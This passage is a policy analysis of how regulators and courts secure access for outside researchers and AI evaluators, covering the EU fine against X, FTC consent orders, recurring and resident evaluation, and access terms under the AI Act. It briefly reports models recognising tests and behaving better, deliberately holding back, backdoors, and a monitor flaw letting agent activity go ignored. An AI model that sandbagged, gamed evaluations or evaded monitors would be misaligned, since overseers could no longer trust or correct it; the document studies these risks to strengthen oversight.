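Under the DSA, a finding of this kind starts a further procedure. X had 60 working days to tell the Commission what it would do about its badges and 90 to deal with advertisements and researchers, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. X had to submit an action plan by the second deadline, in mid-April 2026. Missing that deadline could have led to daily penalties, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

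The Commission consulted the European Board for Digital Services, on which the national regulators sit. On 15 June the Board found X's proposed changes partially adequate but its audit arrangements insufficient, so it judged the whole plan insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan on 15 July. *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) says the Commission had "clarified several points" for X to consider in carrying out the plan, but does not list them. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) describes the accepted version as revised, but the Commission mentions only its own clarifications, so it is unclear how much X changed the plan after the Board objected.

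X promised researchers that it would screen applications faster and without needless questions, stop charging eligible researchers, supply "appropriate volumes of data", and state in its terms that researchers are not contractually prohibited from scraping public data. It has six months, until mid-January 2027, to make these changes. An outside auditor will then assess them, and X must fully carry out any recommendations.

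*EU Commission accepts X action plan to address bloc's digital rules breaches* (Pala, 2026) reports that X has up to six months after implementation to submit the audit report. The report might therefore not arrive until July 2027, 19 months after the fine and almost four years after X's duty to researchers began. Until then, the Commission will have to rely on its own monitoring and on complaints from researchers.

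### What the auditor might check

The Board's doubts about the audit matter because an auditor could easily confirm that X had kept its promises without learning whether researchers could do useful work. X can show that it has an application form, charges no fee and has rewritten its terms, but it is harder to show that the data is complete.

Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, describe a way to check the data that platforms give researchers. During the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, they ran test accounts on Instagram and TikTok and recorded every post the platforms showed them. They then requested the same posts through the interfaces that Meta and TikTok provide for researchers. Meta's interface left out 49.35% of the Instagram posts because the accounts behind them had too few followers. TikTok's interface provided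 32 of the 186 data fields that a web browser receives. On both platforms, much of the missing information concerned the companies' own decisions, such as whether they had labelled a post or reduced its reach.

Both companies could have approved every applicant promptly and free of charge and still supplied this incomplete data. X's published promises do not rule this out either, because they do not define "appropriate volumes". An auditor could repeat the comparison on X, which would test the plan's result and not only the procedure. Scraping makes the comparison possible, so X's promise about scraping is valuable. But X has promised only that its terms will not forbid scraping, and it could still block researchers' software by technical means.

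The choice of auditor is another weak point. X changed its auditor after the only critical report in the first round of DSA audits, according to Bekavac and Palmieri. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, also found that many of this year's auditors declined to judge matters under investigation, saying that regulators had better information. KPMG did this for parts of its TikTok audit, and Deloitte did it for seven risks at the online shop Shein. X's auditor should have less room to decline, because the Commission has finished this part of its investigation and the plan is the subject of the audit.

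The Commission can ask companies to measure whether their remedies work. In the autumn of 2026 it accepted an action plan from the online marketplace Temu, which it had fined €200 million in May for poorly assessing the risk of illegal products. Temu must use "reliable metrics" to show whether its measures reduce that risk, and produce an interim assessment within four months, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*. Similar metrics for X might include the share of eligible applicants it approves, the median wait and the share of visible posts that researchers can retrieve.

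### Whether X's promises will last

Samuel criticizes the plan as opaque, since the public does not know how X will assess applications or how quickly. Samuel also argues that X may have made its promises only to avoid daily penalties, and may drop them when the pressure eases.

X's record gives researchers reason to worry. LK Seiling of the DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory, a research project, runs a tracker to which applicants send their correspondence with platforms. Samuel reports that none of the applicants to X in the tracker had received direct access. X had either rejected them or sent follow-up questions, which sometimes led to long exchanges. The tracker is not a random sample, because researchers with a grievance are more likely to contribute, and X approved a few applications that the tracker missed. But the Commission accepted it as evidence against X, and the Commission's own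 figure of 4.7% supports the same conclusion.

In response to such doubts, the Commission says it will monitor X closely, especially on the issues that the Board raised, and regularly update the Board and the national regulators. This partly addresses the worry about durability, because daily penalties remain possible if X does not carry out the plan. It does little about the opacity, because researchers cannot hold X to clarifications they have not seen. They must test the plan by applying and comparing the outcomes.

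X.AI Holdings, one of X's parent companies, has also asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision (EUR-Lex, *Action brought on 16 February 2026*, 2026). It argues, among other things, that the Commission read duties into Article 40(12) that are not there and was wrong to hold the whole group responsible. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which represents researchers, has asked to take part in the case. Bringing a case does not suspend the decision, so X must carry out the plan in the meantime. But X has a reason to do only the minimum, as Microsoft did while its appeal was pending. If the court accepts the argument about Article 40(12), X could stop doing much of what it has promised.

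In the United States, X is still suing people who study it. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*, reported that X tried to revive claims against two nonprofits that had scraped posts to study hate speech, and that the judges appeared sceptical at the September hearing. X's promise to the Commission does not obviously prevent such lawsuits over past research, and the threat of being sued may deter researchers who would qualify for access.

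### What carries over to AI models

The reasoning about obstruction carries over well. An AI company could also overwhelm evaluators with questions, give a test account a tiny quota, or offer them only what it sells to customers. The X decision supports the view that such conduct can breach a duty to give access even when the company never explicitly refuses. The argument about secrecy partly carries over. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X could hardly call data too sensitive for researchers when it was selling the same data for $5,000 a month. The same reply would work against an AI company that refused evaluators the black-box access it sells to everyone, but not for weights, which most leading developers do not sell.

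Other parts do not carry over to AI evaluation. A post already exists, and the platform only has to hand over a copy. Testing a model makes it produce new answers, uses the company's computing power, and may require a version without safeguards, which could do harm if it leaked. This makes adequate access harder to define and audit. The AI Act has no equivalent of Article 40(12).

From January 2027, Article 40(12) will cover ChatGPT's search function. Bruns (2026) notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine because the DSA has no category for large AI services. The rule fits a chatbot badly because ChatGPT's answers, unlike posts on X, are written privately for one user, and it is doubtful whether they are "publicly accessible" data. A researcher might have a better argument that OpenAI's terms cannot forbid eligible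 researchers from sending the search function automated questions, which is the nearest equivalent of scraping. No court has ruled on this.

### Researchers who sue for access

Researchers can sometimes go to court themselves instead of waiting for the Commission. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin nonprofit that studies public debate around elections, has sued X twice with support from the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a German civil rights organisation.

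The first case was about the German election of February 2025. DRI and the GFF filed it on 4 February, and less than 72 hours later the Berlin Regional Court ordered X to provide data, according to Euronews (2025). After a hearing in May, the court lifted the order. It accepted that DRI could claim data under the DSA but found the case was not urgent enough for emergency proceedings, as heise online's *Data access for researchers* reported. German courts expect applicants for emergency orders to act within a month or two of learning about a problem, and DRI had waited too long.

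For the Hungarian election of 12 April 2026, DRI set X strict deadlines. On 25 November 2025 it applied for data, and X refused. On 23 December the Regional Court, with a different judge, rejected DRI's claim because the court thought German courts had no jurisdiction over X. DRI appealed six days later, according to the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte's (2026) English translation of the appeal judgment.

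On 17 February 2026, the Berlin Court of Appeal ordered X to give DRI access through X's interface until 30 June, without a quota. The ruling took effect immediately and covered information such as the reach of posts about Hungary's election, according to Cyprus Mail's *German court orders X to share data on Hungary's election content* (2026). DRI obtained the order 84 days after applying and 54 days before the vote. The Commission accepted X's action plan three months after the vote.

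*How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026), written by DRI's lawyers and a colleague, describes the court's reasoning. A company must normally be sued where it is based, which for X means Ireland, where litigation is expensive. The court instead treated the denial of data as a civil wrong, for which claimants can sue where they suffer the harm. It held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right that they can enforce in court themselves. It rejected X's arguments that only individuals can be researchers and that DRI was an activist organisation with political aims. It also found six months of data, three before the election and three after, proportionate to the research.

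The judgment is final, according to *Data access under the DSA*, published by Hausfeld, the law firm that represented DRI. Courts in other countries may still disagree, and so may other German courts, since an appeal court's ruling does not formally bind them. The judgment covered only one organisation and one election, so the next researcher may also have to sue. An individual lawsuit is a fast way to get data by a deadline, while the action plan, if it works, should help everyone who qualifies.

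An AI evaluator could not use this route to get access to a general-purpose model, because Article 92 gives researchers no right that a court could enforce. If lawmakers wanted evaluators to be able to sue, they could copy Article 40(12) and specify which country's courts have jurisdiction. DRI would not have needed to appeal if the law had specified this.

### Twenty-year orders in the United States

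The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, imposes much longer remedies. It enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation. It therefore often settles cases with a *consent order*, in which the company accepts certain duties, commonly for 20 years and typically without admitting wrongdoing.

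In privacy and data security cases, the company usually has to run a compliance programme and hire an independent professional to assess it every two years. It must also keep records, report to the FTC and answer the agency's requests for documents. A full 20-year order can produce about ten outside assessments, while X's action plan includes only one audit. The assessor examines the company's programme and reports to the FTC, so the order gives no rights to independent researchers.

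If the company breaks the order, the legal steps are as follows:

1. The FTC investigates, using the reports and records that the order requires.
2. It notifies the Department of Justice, which has 45 days to decide whether to sue. If the department does not, the FTC can sue in its own name.
3. A federal court can impose a penalty for each violation, up to $53,088 at the 2025 rate, and order the company to comply. When a company continues to disobey, each day counts as a separate violation.
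4. The parties often settle, in which case the company pays an agreed sum and accepts a stricter order.

A single continuing failure, such as shutting out the assessor for a year, would therefore cost at most $19.4 million. Under the AI Act, a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion could owe up to about €500 million for the same year. American penalties become large when the government can count a violation for each person affected, as it could with Facebook.

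Facebook accepted a 20-year order in 2012, after the FTC accused it of misleading users about their privacy. In 2019 the government alleged that Facebook had broken the order during a period when its outside assessor had approved its privacy programme. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, and a judge approved the settlement in 2020. The new order let the FTC approve and remove the assessor, and required the assessor to gather evidence independently rather than rely mainly on statements by management. The FTC could make these improvements because the first order had given it grounds to act again.

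X has been through the same process, starting in 2011, when Twitter accepted an order over poor data security. In 2022 it paid $150 million for targeting ads with phone numbers and email addresses that people had provided for account security, and it accepted a new order. Musk bought the company later that year. In 2023 X asked a federal court to end or change the order, and the court refused. The duties survived a change of owner, which a voluntary promise might not have done.

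The FTC can also reopen an order without going to court, and tighten or cancel it, if the facts, the law or the public interest require it. In 2023 the agency proposed to tighten Facebook's order, including by banning its parent company, Meta, from profiting from children's data, and Meta sued to stop it. In December 2025 the agency cancelled a 20-year order it had made a year earlier against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. It did so in response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for a review of orders that burden AI innovation.

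The FTC's AI orders through the end of 2025 involved smaller sellers and companies that used AI, not the developers of the leading models. In 2023, for example, it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security, after the technology had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The order required outside assessments of Rite Aid's data security but left the company responsible for testing any facial recognition it adopted after the ban.

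An order against a leading AI developer could go further and require outsiders to test the model itself. The FTC would first need evidence of an unfair or deceptive practice. It might have a case if a developer told customers that independent experts had tested its model but had given them only a weakened version. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, the state's disclosure law for frontier developers, but the law does not provide for an outside assessor. California would have to obtain one through a settlement or court order, which would need to name the versions to be tested and state how much of the model the assessor could see.

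## Recurring access and why one evaluation goes out of date

A settlement or court order that names the model versions to test loses its value once the company replaces them. *Recurring access* lets evaluators return on fixed dates or after certain events, keep a standing connection to the system, or work inside the company.

### Why a finding expires

A finding applies to the version the evaluator tested, under the conditions of the test. Suppose an evaluator finds in January that a model scores women's loan applications 0.15 lower than men's, and the company retrains the model in March. By April the gap might have closed or doubled, and nobody outside the company can tell which.

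Companies often keep training a model after they release it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. An accurate report on the March version could still have missed the problem.

The product around the model changes too. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other subjects, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. A test of the model without that prompt would probably have missed the problem. New tools can matter even more, because a model that is harmless when it can only write text may be dangerous once it can run commands on a computer. A company can also loosen a safety filter without telling anybody.

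Sometimes the company does not know that anything has changed. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that three faults in its infrastructure had made some of Claude's answers worse, affecting 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes cases where a provider swaps one model for another from cases where it believes it has served the same model throughout. In both, the evaluator's results may no longer describe what users get.

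A finding can go out of date even if the model and the product stay the same, because somebody may discover a new way around the safeguards. The timing of a test also matters before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of OpenAI's o3 in which signs in the model's written reasoning that it suspected a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one phase of training. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so a late test could be less informative than an early one.

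### Detecting a change of model

An evaluator without access to a company's internal systems can still compare a model's replies with those of a known version. Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed a statistical method for this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They collected several replies to each prompt from a commercial interface and from the original weights, then tested whether both sets could have come from the same model. Of 31 interfaces offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave replies that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights.

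A provider that wanted to hide a substitution could look out for such tests, since few ordinary customers send the same prompt ten times. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a method that is harder to spot. It works roughly as follows:

1. The evaluator sends a prompt to the provider and receives a reply.
2. The evaluator runs an authentic copy of the model on the same prompt many times.
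3. The evaluator gives every reply a score and finds where the provider's reply ranks among the authentic ones.
4. The evaluator repeats this with many different prompts.

If the provider is serving the authentic model, each reply is equally likely to land at any rank, so the ranks spread evenly. If they bunch together, the provider is probably serving a different model. The method detected fully substituted models, models retrained to be harmful, and *quantised* models, whose weights the provider stores less precisely to save money.

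A provider can also mix a few replies from a cheaper model into the authentic ones. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examined this tactic and others, such as recognising well-known test questions and answering them with the right model. According to *Referential Security*, the 2025 paper concluded that software alone is unreliable against subtle substitutions.

Later work has narrowed that gap. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of earlier tests. Honest providers serve the same model in different legitimate ways, which a sensitive test may mistake for cheating. The paper's method kept false alarms within the preset limit on all 26 honest interfaces checked. With a few hundred requests, which cost cents, it also detected a provider that answered only 10% of requests with another model.

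These methods need an authentic copy of the model to compare against. Anyone can get one if the model's weights are published, but outsiders can't get one for the models behind ChatGPT or Claude. An outsider can identify some models from their style, and *Referential Security* describes a tool that uses eight prompts to tell 42 versions apart with over 95% accuracy. An outsider can also compare today's replies with last month's. A difference would show that something had changed, but not what had changed or whether the change was dangerous.

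A regulator could do better, because the European Commission's implementing regulation says that access to a general-purpose model may include its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. The AI Office could keep a reference copy of the model from its first evaluation, or require the company to run one, and later check whether the public version still matched. A mismatch would be a reason to evaluate again.

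### Four designs for recurring access

Under access by *calendar*, evaluators return on fixed dates, as in the yearly audits under the Digital Services Act. This is easy to enforce because a missed date is a clear breach, but it does not cover what happens between the dates. The company also knows when the evaluator is coming and can hold back a risky change until the evaluator has left. Charnock and colleagues list another option, unannounced assessments at times the evaluator chooses.

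Under *event-based* access, a new version, an incident or a complaint triggers an evaluation. This directs evaluators to where something has happened, but someone must first notice the event and decide that it counts. If the company does both, it can avoid an evaluation by calling a substantial change a minor update. Event-based access also misses changes that are too small to trigger an evaluation individually but add up over time.

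A *standing connection* lets the evaluator query the system at any time, and software can repeat the same tests every day. These tests should catch sudden changes in the system's answers to them, but they will miss faults that nobody has written a test for. The evaluator can also test only the models that the company has connected. The model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face was unreleased, so a connection to ChatGPT would have revealed nothing about it. The company may also recognise the evaluator's account and treat it differently.

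A *resident evaluator* works inside the company and can see unreleased models, monitoring systems and staff discussions. This design covers the most, but it needs scarce experts, and the evaluators may grow close to the people they are evaluating.

If a company makes a material change to its system every six weeks, it produces about nine versions a year. A yearly audit tests one of them and leaves about eight untested.

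The count of versions makes the evaluators' coverage look better than it is, because an evaluation takes time. Suppose each evaluation takes four weeks and starts on the day the version is released. When it ends, that version will be in use for only two more weeks.

| When evaluators test | Versions tested in a year | Weeks in which the public version has a finished evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 1 of 9 | 2 |
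| Every three months | 4 of 9 | 8 |
| After every release | 9 of 9 | 17 |
| Before every release | 9 of 9 | 52 |

Testing before release covers the whole year, but the company must hold back each version for four weeks. Shortening each evaluation to one week would also help, because testing after every release would then cover about 43 weeks instead of 17. But short evaluations may find less. In their earlier paper on model access, Charnock and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some evaluations last more than 20 business days.

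The table overstates the loss in one respect, because a finding about one version is some evidence about the next if little has changed. An evaluator could therefore run a few quick tests on each new version and repeat the full evaluation only if the results change. This requires the evaluator to learn what the company changed, and the company may be the only one that knows.

### Successive requests under the AI Act

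Article 92 of the AI Act neither limits the AI Office to one request for access nor provides for repeated requests. The Commission's implementing regulation does not mention them either. The AI Office can therefore probably ask again, but each request needs its own reasons and deadline.

Repeated access could take more work when the AI Office is checking compliance, because a company could argue after each material change that the Office should first ask for documents about the new version. An investigation of systemic risk would avoid that argument. For either purpose, consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board each time would be slow if the Office treated every six-week update as requiring a new evaluation.

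A single evaluation with several rounds of access would be more practical. The implementing regulation requires access to suit the evaluation's objectives and lets the Commission set the conditions. If the stated objective were to track changes in a model's hacking ability over six months, one round of access would not achieve it. A company might cite the Microsoft ruling against the monitoring trustee, but that trustee's role had no end date and was independent of the Commission. An evaluation that ended after six months and stayed under the Commission's control would avoid both problems.

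The request must also cover later versions. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model remains the same model when its provider develops it further after the main training run. On that view, one decision could cover successive updates, but a model from a new main training run would need a separate decision. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so a decision that expressly names future updates would be safer.

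Article 14(4) of the implementing regulation, Regulation 2026/1755, comes closest to providing for a standing connection. It covers information that a provider shares in real or near-real time through an API or equivalent. The Commission must define how the sharing works and how long it lasts. It may, but need not, first invite the provider to propose other methods.

This could support a live feed of security alerts, for example, or of statistics on attempted misuse. The article sets no maximum period, but the connection must have a defined duration, so it cannot be endless. The article's main weakness is its place among rules on how documents reach the Commission and who must sign them, so it probably covers only information that a company already has to provide. The Commission would still need a request under Article 91 or an access decision under Article 92.

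The access decision matters more when evaluators query the model through a connection, since it can specify the connection's speed and capacity. The Commission can also require the provider to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity where the integrity or confidentiality of the evaluation demands it. That would make it harder for a company to study the tests and prepare the next version of its model for them.

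Article 6(2) of the regulation also fills part of the gap that Article 93 leaves on cases closed by binding commitments. Where the proceedings could have led to a fine, the Commission can reopen them if the provider breaks its commitments, the agreed measures do not work, the Commission relied on misleading information, or the model's systemic risks change significantly. A much more capable update could meet the last condition.

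European law therefore permits repeated evaluations but does not require the AI Office to carry them out on any schedule. How often evaluators return will depend largely on the Office's staff and priorities.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, places greater demands on companies. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, while other companies must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the duties concerning outside evaluators.

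That chapter requires a company to complete a full risk assessment before it puts one of the most advanced models on the market. Under Appendix 3.5, "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" must test the model as part of this assessment, in addition to the company's own staff. A company can do without outside evaluators if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. It can also do without them if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

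The exception for similar models is sensible for small updates, since there are too few evaluators to repeat every evaluation. But it depends on the company's own judgement that the new model is no more dangerous, based partly on quick benchmark tests. Outside evaluators might be most useful for checking that judgement.

After release, the Code requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to three things:

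- the most capable version on the market;
- that version's written reasoning, where it exists;
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards.

The company publishes its criteria for selecting applicants. It may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow rules on matters such as user data and the disclosure of security flaws. It can normally delay the publication of findings by at most 30 business days.

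These duties would let outsiders keep testing a model after the attention around its launch has faded, and the version without safeguards would let them tell changes in the model from changes in its filters. But the Code does not say how many evaluators are adequate or how long their access must last. Charnock and colleagues make a similar complaint in their earlier paper about the "appropriate" access that the Code promises evaluators. An evaluator whom a company turns away has no clear right to sue, unlike researchers under Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act. The AI Office can ask the company for an explanation, as it did in August 2026 when it asked about outside evaluators.

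The Code also requires a signatory to update its report to the AI Office when it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because further training or new tools have changed what the model can do, or because of a serious incident. For its most capable models, the signatory must normally send an update at least every six months. These updates cover the company's own assessment and do not always involve a new outside evaluation. If a model changed materially every six weeks, four versions could appear between two routine reports, although the more serious changes should trigger their own reports.

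### Resident evaluators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two at each site. Federal rules require the operator to give them an office and the same immediate access that regular employees have. Plant staff may not tell others that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

AI companies have begun to copy parts of this arrangement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic, the company he runs, to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. He cited banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. In November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, made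 embedded evaluators one of five principles for AI legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, and two limits on the pace of development.

A law compelling access would considerably change the position of the evaluators now at Anthropic, who are there because the company agreed to admit them. A nuclear inspector, by contrast, works for the government and enters by right. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require embedded evaluators at the companies with the most powerful systems.

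In an early trial of a resident evaluator in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The evaluator found that changing a single setting could make the agents' activity appear to come from a different source, so that the monitors ignored it. No test of Claude through its public interface would have revealed this flaw. Charnock and colleagues report that METR called it "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the infrastructure.

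Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues on similar grounds that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the facts of the incident support the conclusion.

Six METR employees now have offices, equipment and access at Anthropic roughly equivalent to those of its risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. But they still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which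 outsiders could hardly judge from a released model. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September.

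### Growing close to the company

A resident evaluator depends on the company's staff for explanations and sees them every day. Over months, the evaluator may start to share their view of which risks are worth reporting, or hope to work for the company. This can happen without any bribe or threat, and without the evaluator noticing.

Regulators in other industries have tried to protect the independence of their inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally moves inspectors to another site after seven years at most. Certain senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar waiting periods for AI evaluators, but mainly to stop them from taking secrets to a competitor. A ban on joining the company they evaluate would better protect their independence.

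Financial ties can make an evaluator similarly close to a company before the evaluation begins. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Its first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that already had a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work, and that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Accenture may do the work honestly, but it could lose other business with Anthropic if its report is harsh.

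Even a resident inspector who stays independent can miss a serious fault. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. The regulator had inspectors at the site while the damage developed, but they had many systems to watch and relied partly on what the operator told them, as AI evaluators do.

These weaknesses are a reason to combine resident evaluators with other designs. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least quarterly, and targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes. Evaluators who work outside the company would still be useful. Goyal and colleagues describe a range from a few embedded evaluators with deep access to many independent ones with less. An academic with only a public account sees far less than a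 resident but has no working relationships at the company that might discourage criticism.

### The effect of more frequent inspections

More frequent access does not guarantee better behaviour. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment with 960 industrial plants reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). The regulator doubled the rate of inspections for a randomly chosen group of plants and had to assign the extra visits at random instead of choosing where to send inspectors.

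The plants with extra inspections complied only slightly more often than the others. The random visits also found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself. When it used its own judgement, the regulator visited half the plants less than once a year, but it might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a model of the regulator's choices, Duflo and colleagues estimated that its targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have.

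The comparison with AI is loose. The Indian regulator could choose among hundreds of factories and knew from years of experience which ones were dirty. The AI Office supervises far fewer leading developers and has had its powers over their models only since August 2026. It mainly has to decide which version, ability or safeguard to test, rather than which company to visit, and it does not yet have a long record of findings to guide it. Its best clues will probably come from incident reports, complaints and unexplained changes in a model's answers.

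The experiment therefore gives some support to basing access on events rather than scheduling audits more often. In the example above, two audits a year instead of one would still leave seven of nine versions untested, and evaluators with no sign of trouble to guide them could easily pick the wrong two. But a regulator that only followed up signs of trouble would never visit a company that hid them well, so some unpredictable visits are worth keeping even if most find nothing.

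## The terms on which evaluators are let in

Evaluators who can return every month will still learn little if each visit allows them only a few slow queries to a heavily filtered model. The *terms of access* are the conditions under which an evaluator works. Suppose two companies obey an order to open a model for testing. One gives evaluators a month of fast access to a version without safeguards. The other gives them an ordinary customer account for three days and reads every test. The evaluators at the second company could easily miss a dangerous ability.

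Who sets the terms depends on how the evaluator gets in. When the Commission evaluates a general-purpose model under Article 92 of the AI Act, it sets most of the terms in its decision. A company that engages evaluators under the Code of Practice negotiates the terms with them, within the Code's limits. Anyone who tests a model through an ordinary account must accept the terms of service, which the company writes and can change.

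### The Commission's access decision

Under Article 2 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, this decision must specify the technical means, the components, the tools, the conditions of access and the deadline. Any minimum speed it sets can cover both latency (the wait for each reply) and throughput (the amount of work the connection can handle in a given time).

The European Commission can demand access to an API, source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, as well as the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the evaluator is using it. It can also demand every level of access that the company gives its own employees, and the wording does not limit it to that. The comparison with employees helps evaluators, because a company can hardly call a kind of access impossible when its engineers use it every day. The law firm CMS drew attention to the breadth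 of these powers when the Commission published its draft in March 2026.

The company must also ensure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede an appropriate evaluation. Other constraints might include a contract that evaluators must sign before they can log in, or a rule that they may work only while an employee is present. A company could argue that an obstacle is not material or that a test is not appropriate, so it helps if the Commission's decision is precise. The Commission can justify access to a model's activations more easily if it says it wants to know whether the model hides an ability to hack than if it says only that it is checking compliance.

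Articles 2 to 4 do not specify which versions of the model the company must provide. They also do not specify how long an evaluation may last, since the deadline in Article 2 concerns when the company must open the model. The articles do not mention payment, the evaluator's liability for accidental damage, or publication. The Commission can settle some of these points as "conditions" in its decision, although a company could challenge any condition that is not necessary for the evaluation.

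### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues tried to make the Code of Practice's vague promises of access concrete by defining three levels, each combining access to the model, information about it and time. Level 1 gives black-box access with basic information and might suit a minor update. Level 2 gives grey-box access with more information, for a release much more capable than the last. Level 3 gives white-box access with comprehensive information, for example when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation.

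Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into software and has 50 test programs, each with a hidden flaw. The public product breaks into two of them. The model may be bad at hacking, or it may be refusing, succeeding only rarely or deliberately holding back.

| Level | What the evaluator would request | What this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A version without training to refuse, with the safety filters off; its written reasoning; the system prompt; at least 20 business days | Whether refusals or filters explain the low score |
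| 2 | Everything in level 1, plus permission to retrain the model on solved hacking tasks; the probability of each word; the methods of the company's own hacking tests | Whether the model has abilities that ordinary prompts seldom bring out |
| 3 | Everything in level 2, plus activations and gradients (signals used in training); a breakdown of the training data; full reports of the company's tests; more than 20 business days | Whether the model shows internal signs of recognising the test and holding back |

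The probabilities in level 2 help evaluators detect rare successes. Suppose breaking into one program depends on a single command, which the model chooses with a probability of 0.002. An evaluator who runs the test 20 times has a 96% chance of never seeing it succeed (0.998²⁰ ≈ 0.96), while an attacker who could try 1,000 times would have an 86% chance of at least one success. An evaluator who knows the right command and can read its probability would see the 0.002 directly.

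Charnock and colleagues match their levels to three standards in the Code, which calls them "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative". This is their own interpretation, based on what companies had made public about past evaluations. They knew of no outside evaluator who had received white-box access to a closed model, so they placed it beyond the state of the art. Under this method, companies' past reluctance to give access lowers the standard. The Code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, lists activations and gradients among what evaluators should receive "as appropriate". An evaluator could therefore argue that the Code already requires parts of level 3 when a test needs them.

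Charnock and colleagues consider level 2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. They also warn that one kind of access cannot replace another. An evaluator who has every document about a model but cannot look inside the network could still miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour.

### Version, speed, time and information

A company can give evaluators deep access to the wrong version of a model. The Code entitles them to the version with the fewest safeguards, but the company must supply a *helpful-only* model (one it has not trained to refuse requests) only "if it exists". If it doesn't, the Commission could ask for permission to retrain the model, which can remove refusals.

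Limits on request rates can also prevent an evaluation. Suppose an evaluator has 500 tasks, attempts each one 20 times and needs 100 requests per attempt, for a total of a million requests. At 60 requests a minute, the tests take nearly 12 days of continuous running. At ten a minute they take more than 69 days, but the evaluator has only 20 business days, or four weeks. The company can therefore grant all the access the evaluator asked for and still prevent the evaluation. The Commission can avoid this by setting a minimum throughput in its decision. Evaluators under the Code can point to its promise of adequate computing power, but a researcher with an ordinary account has to accept the company's limit.

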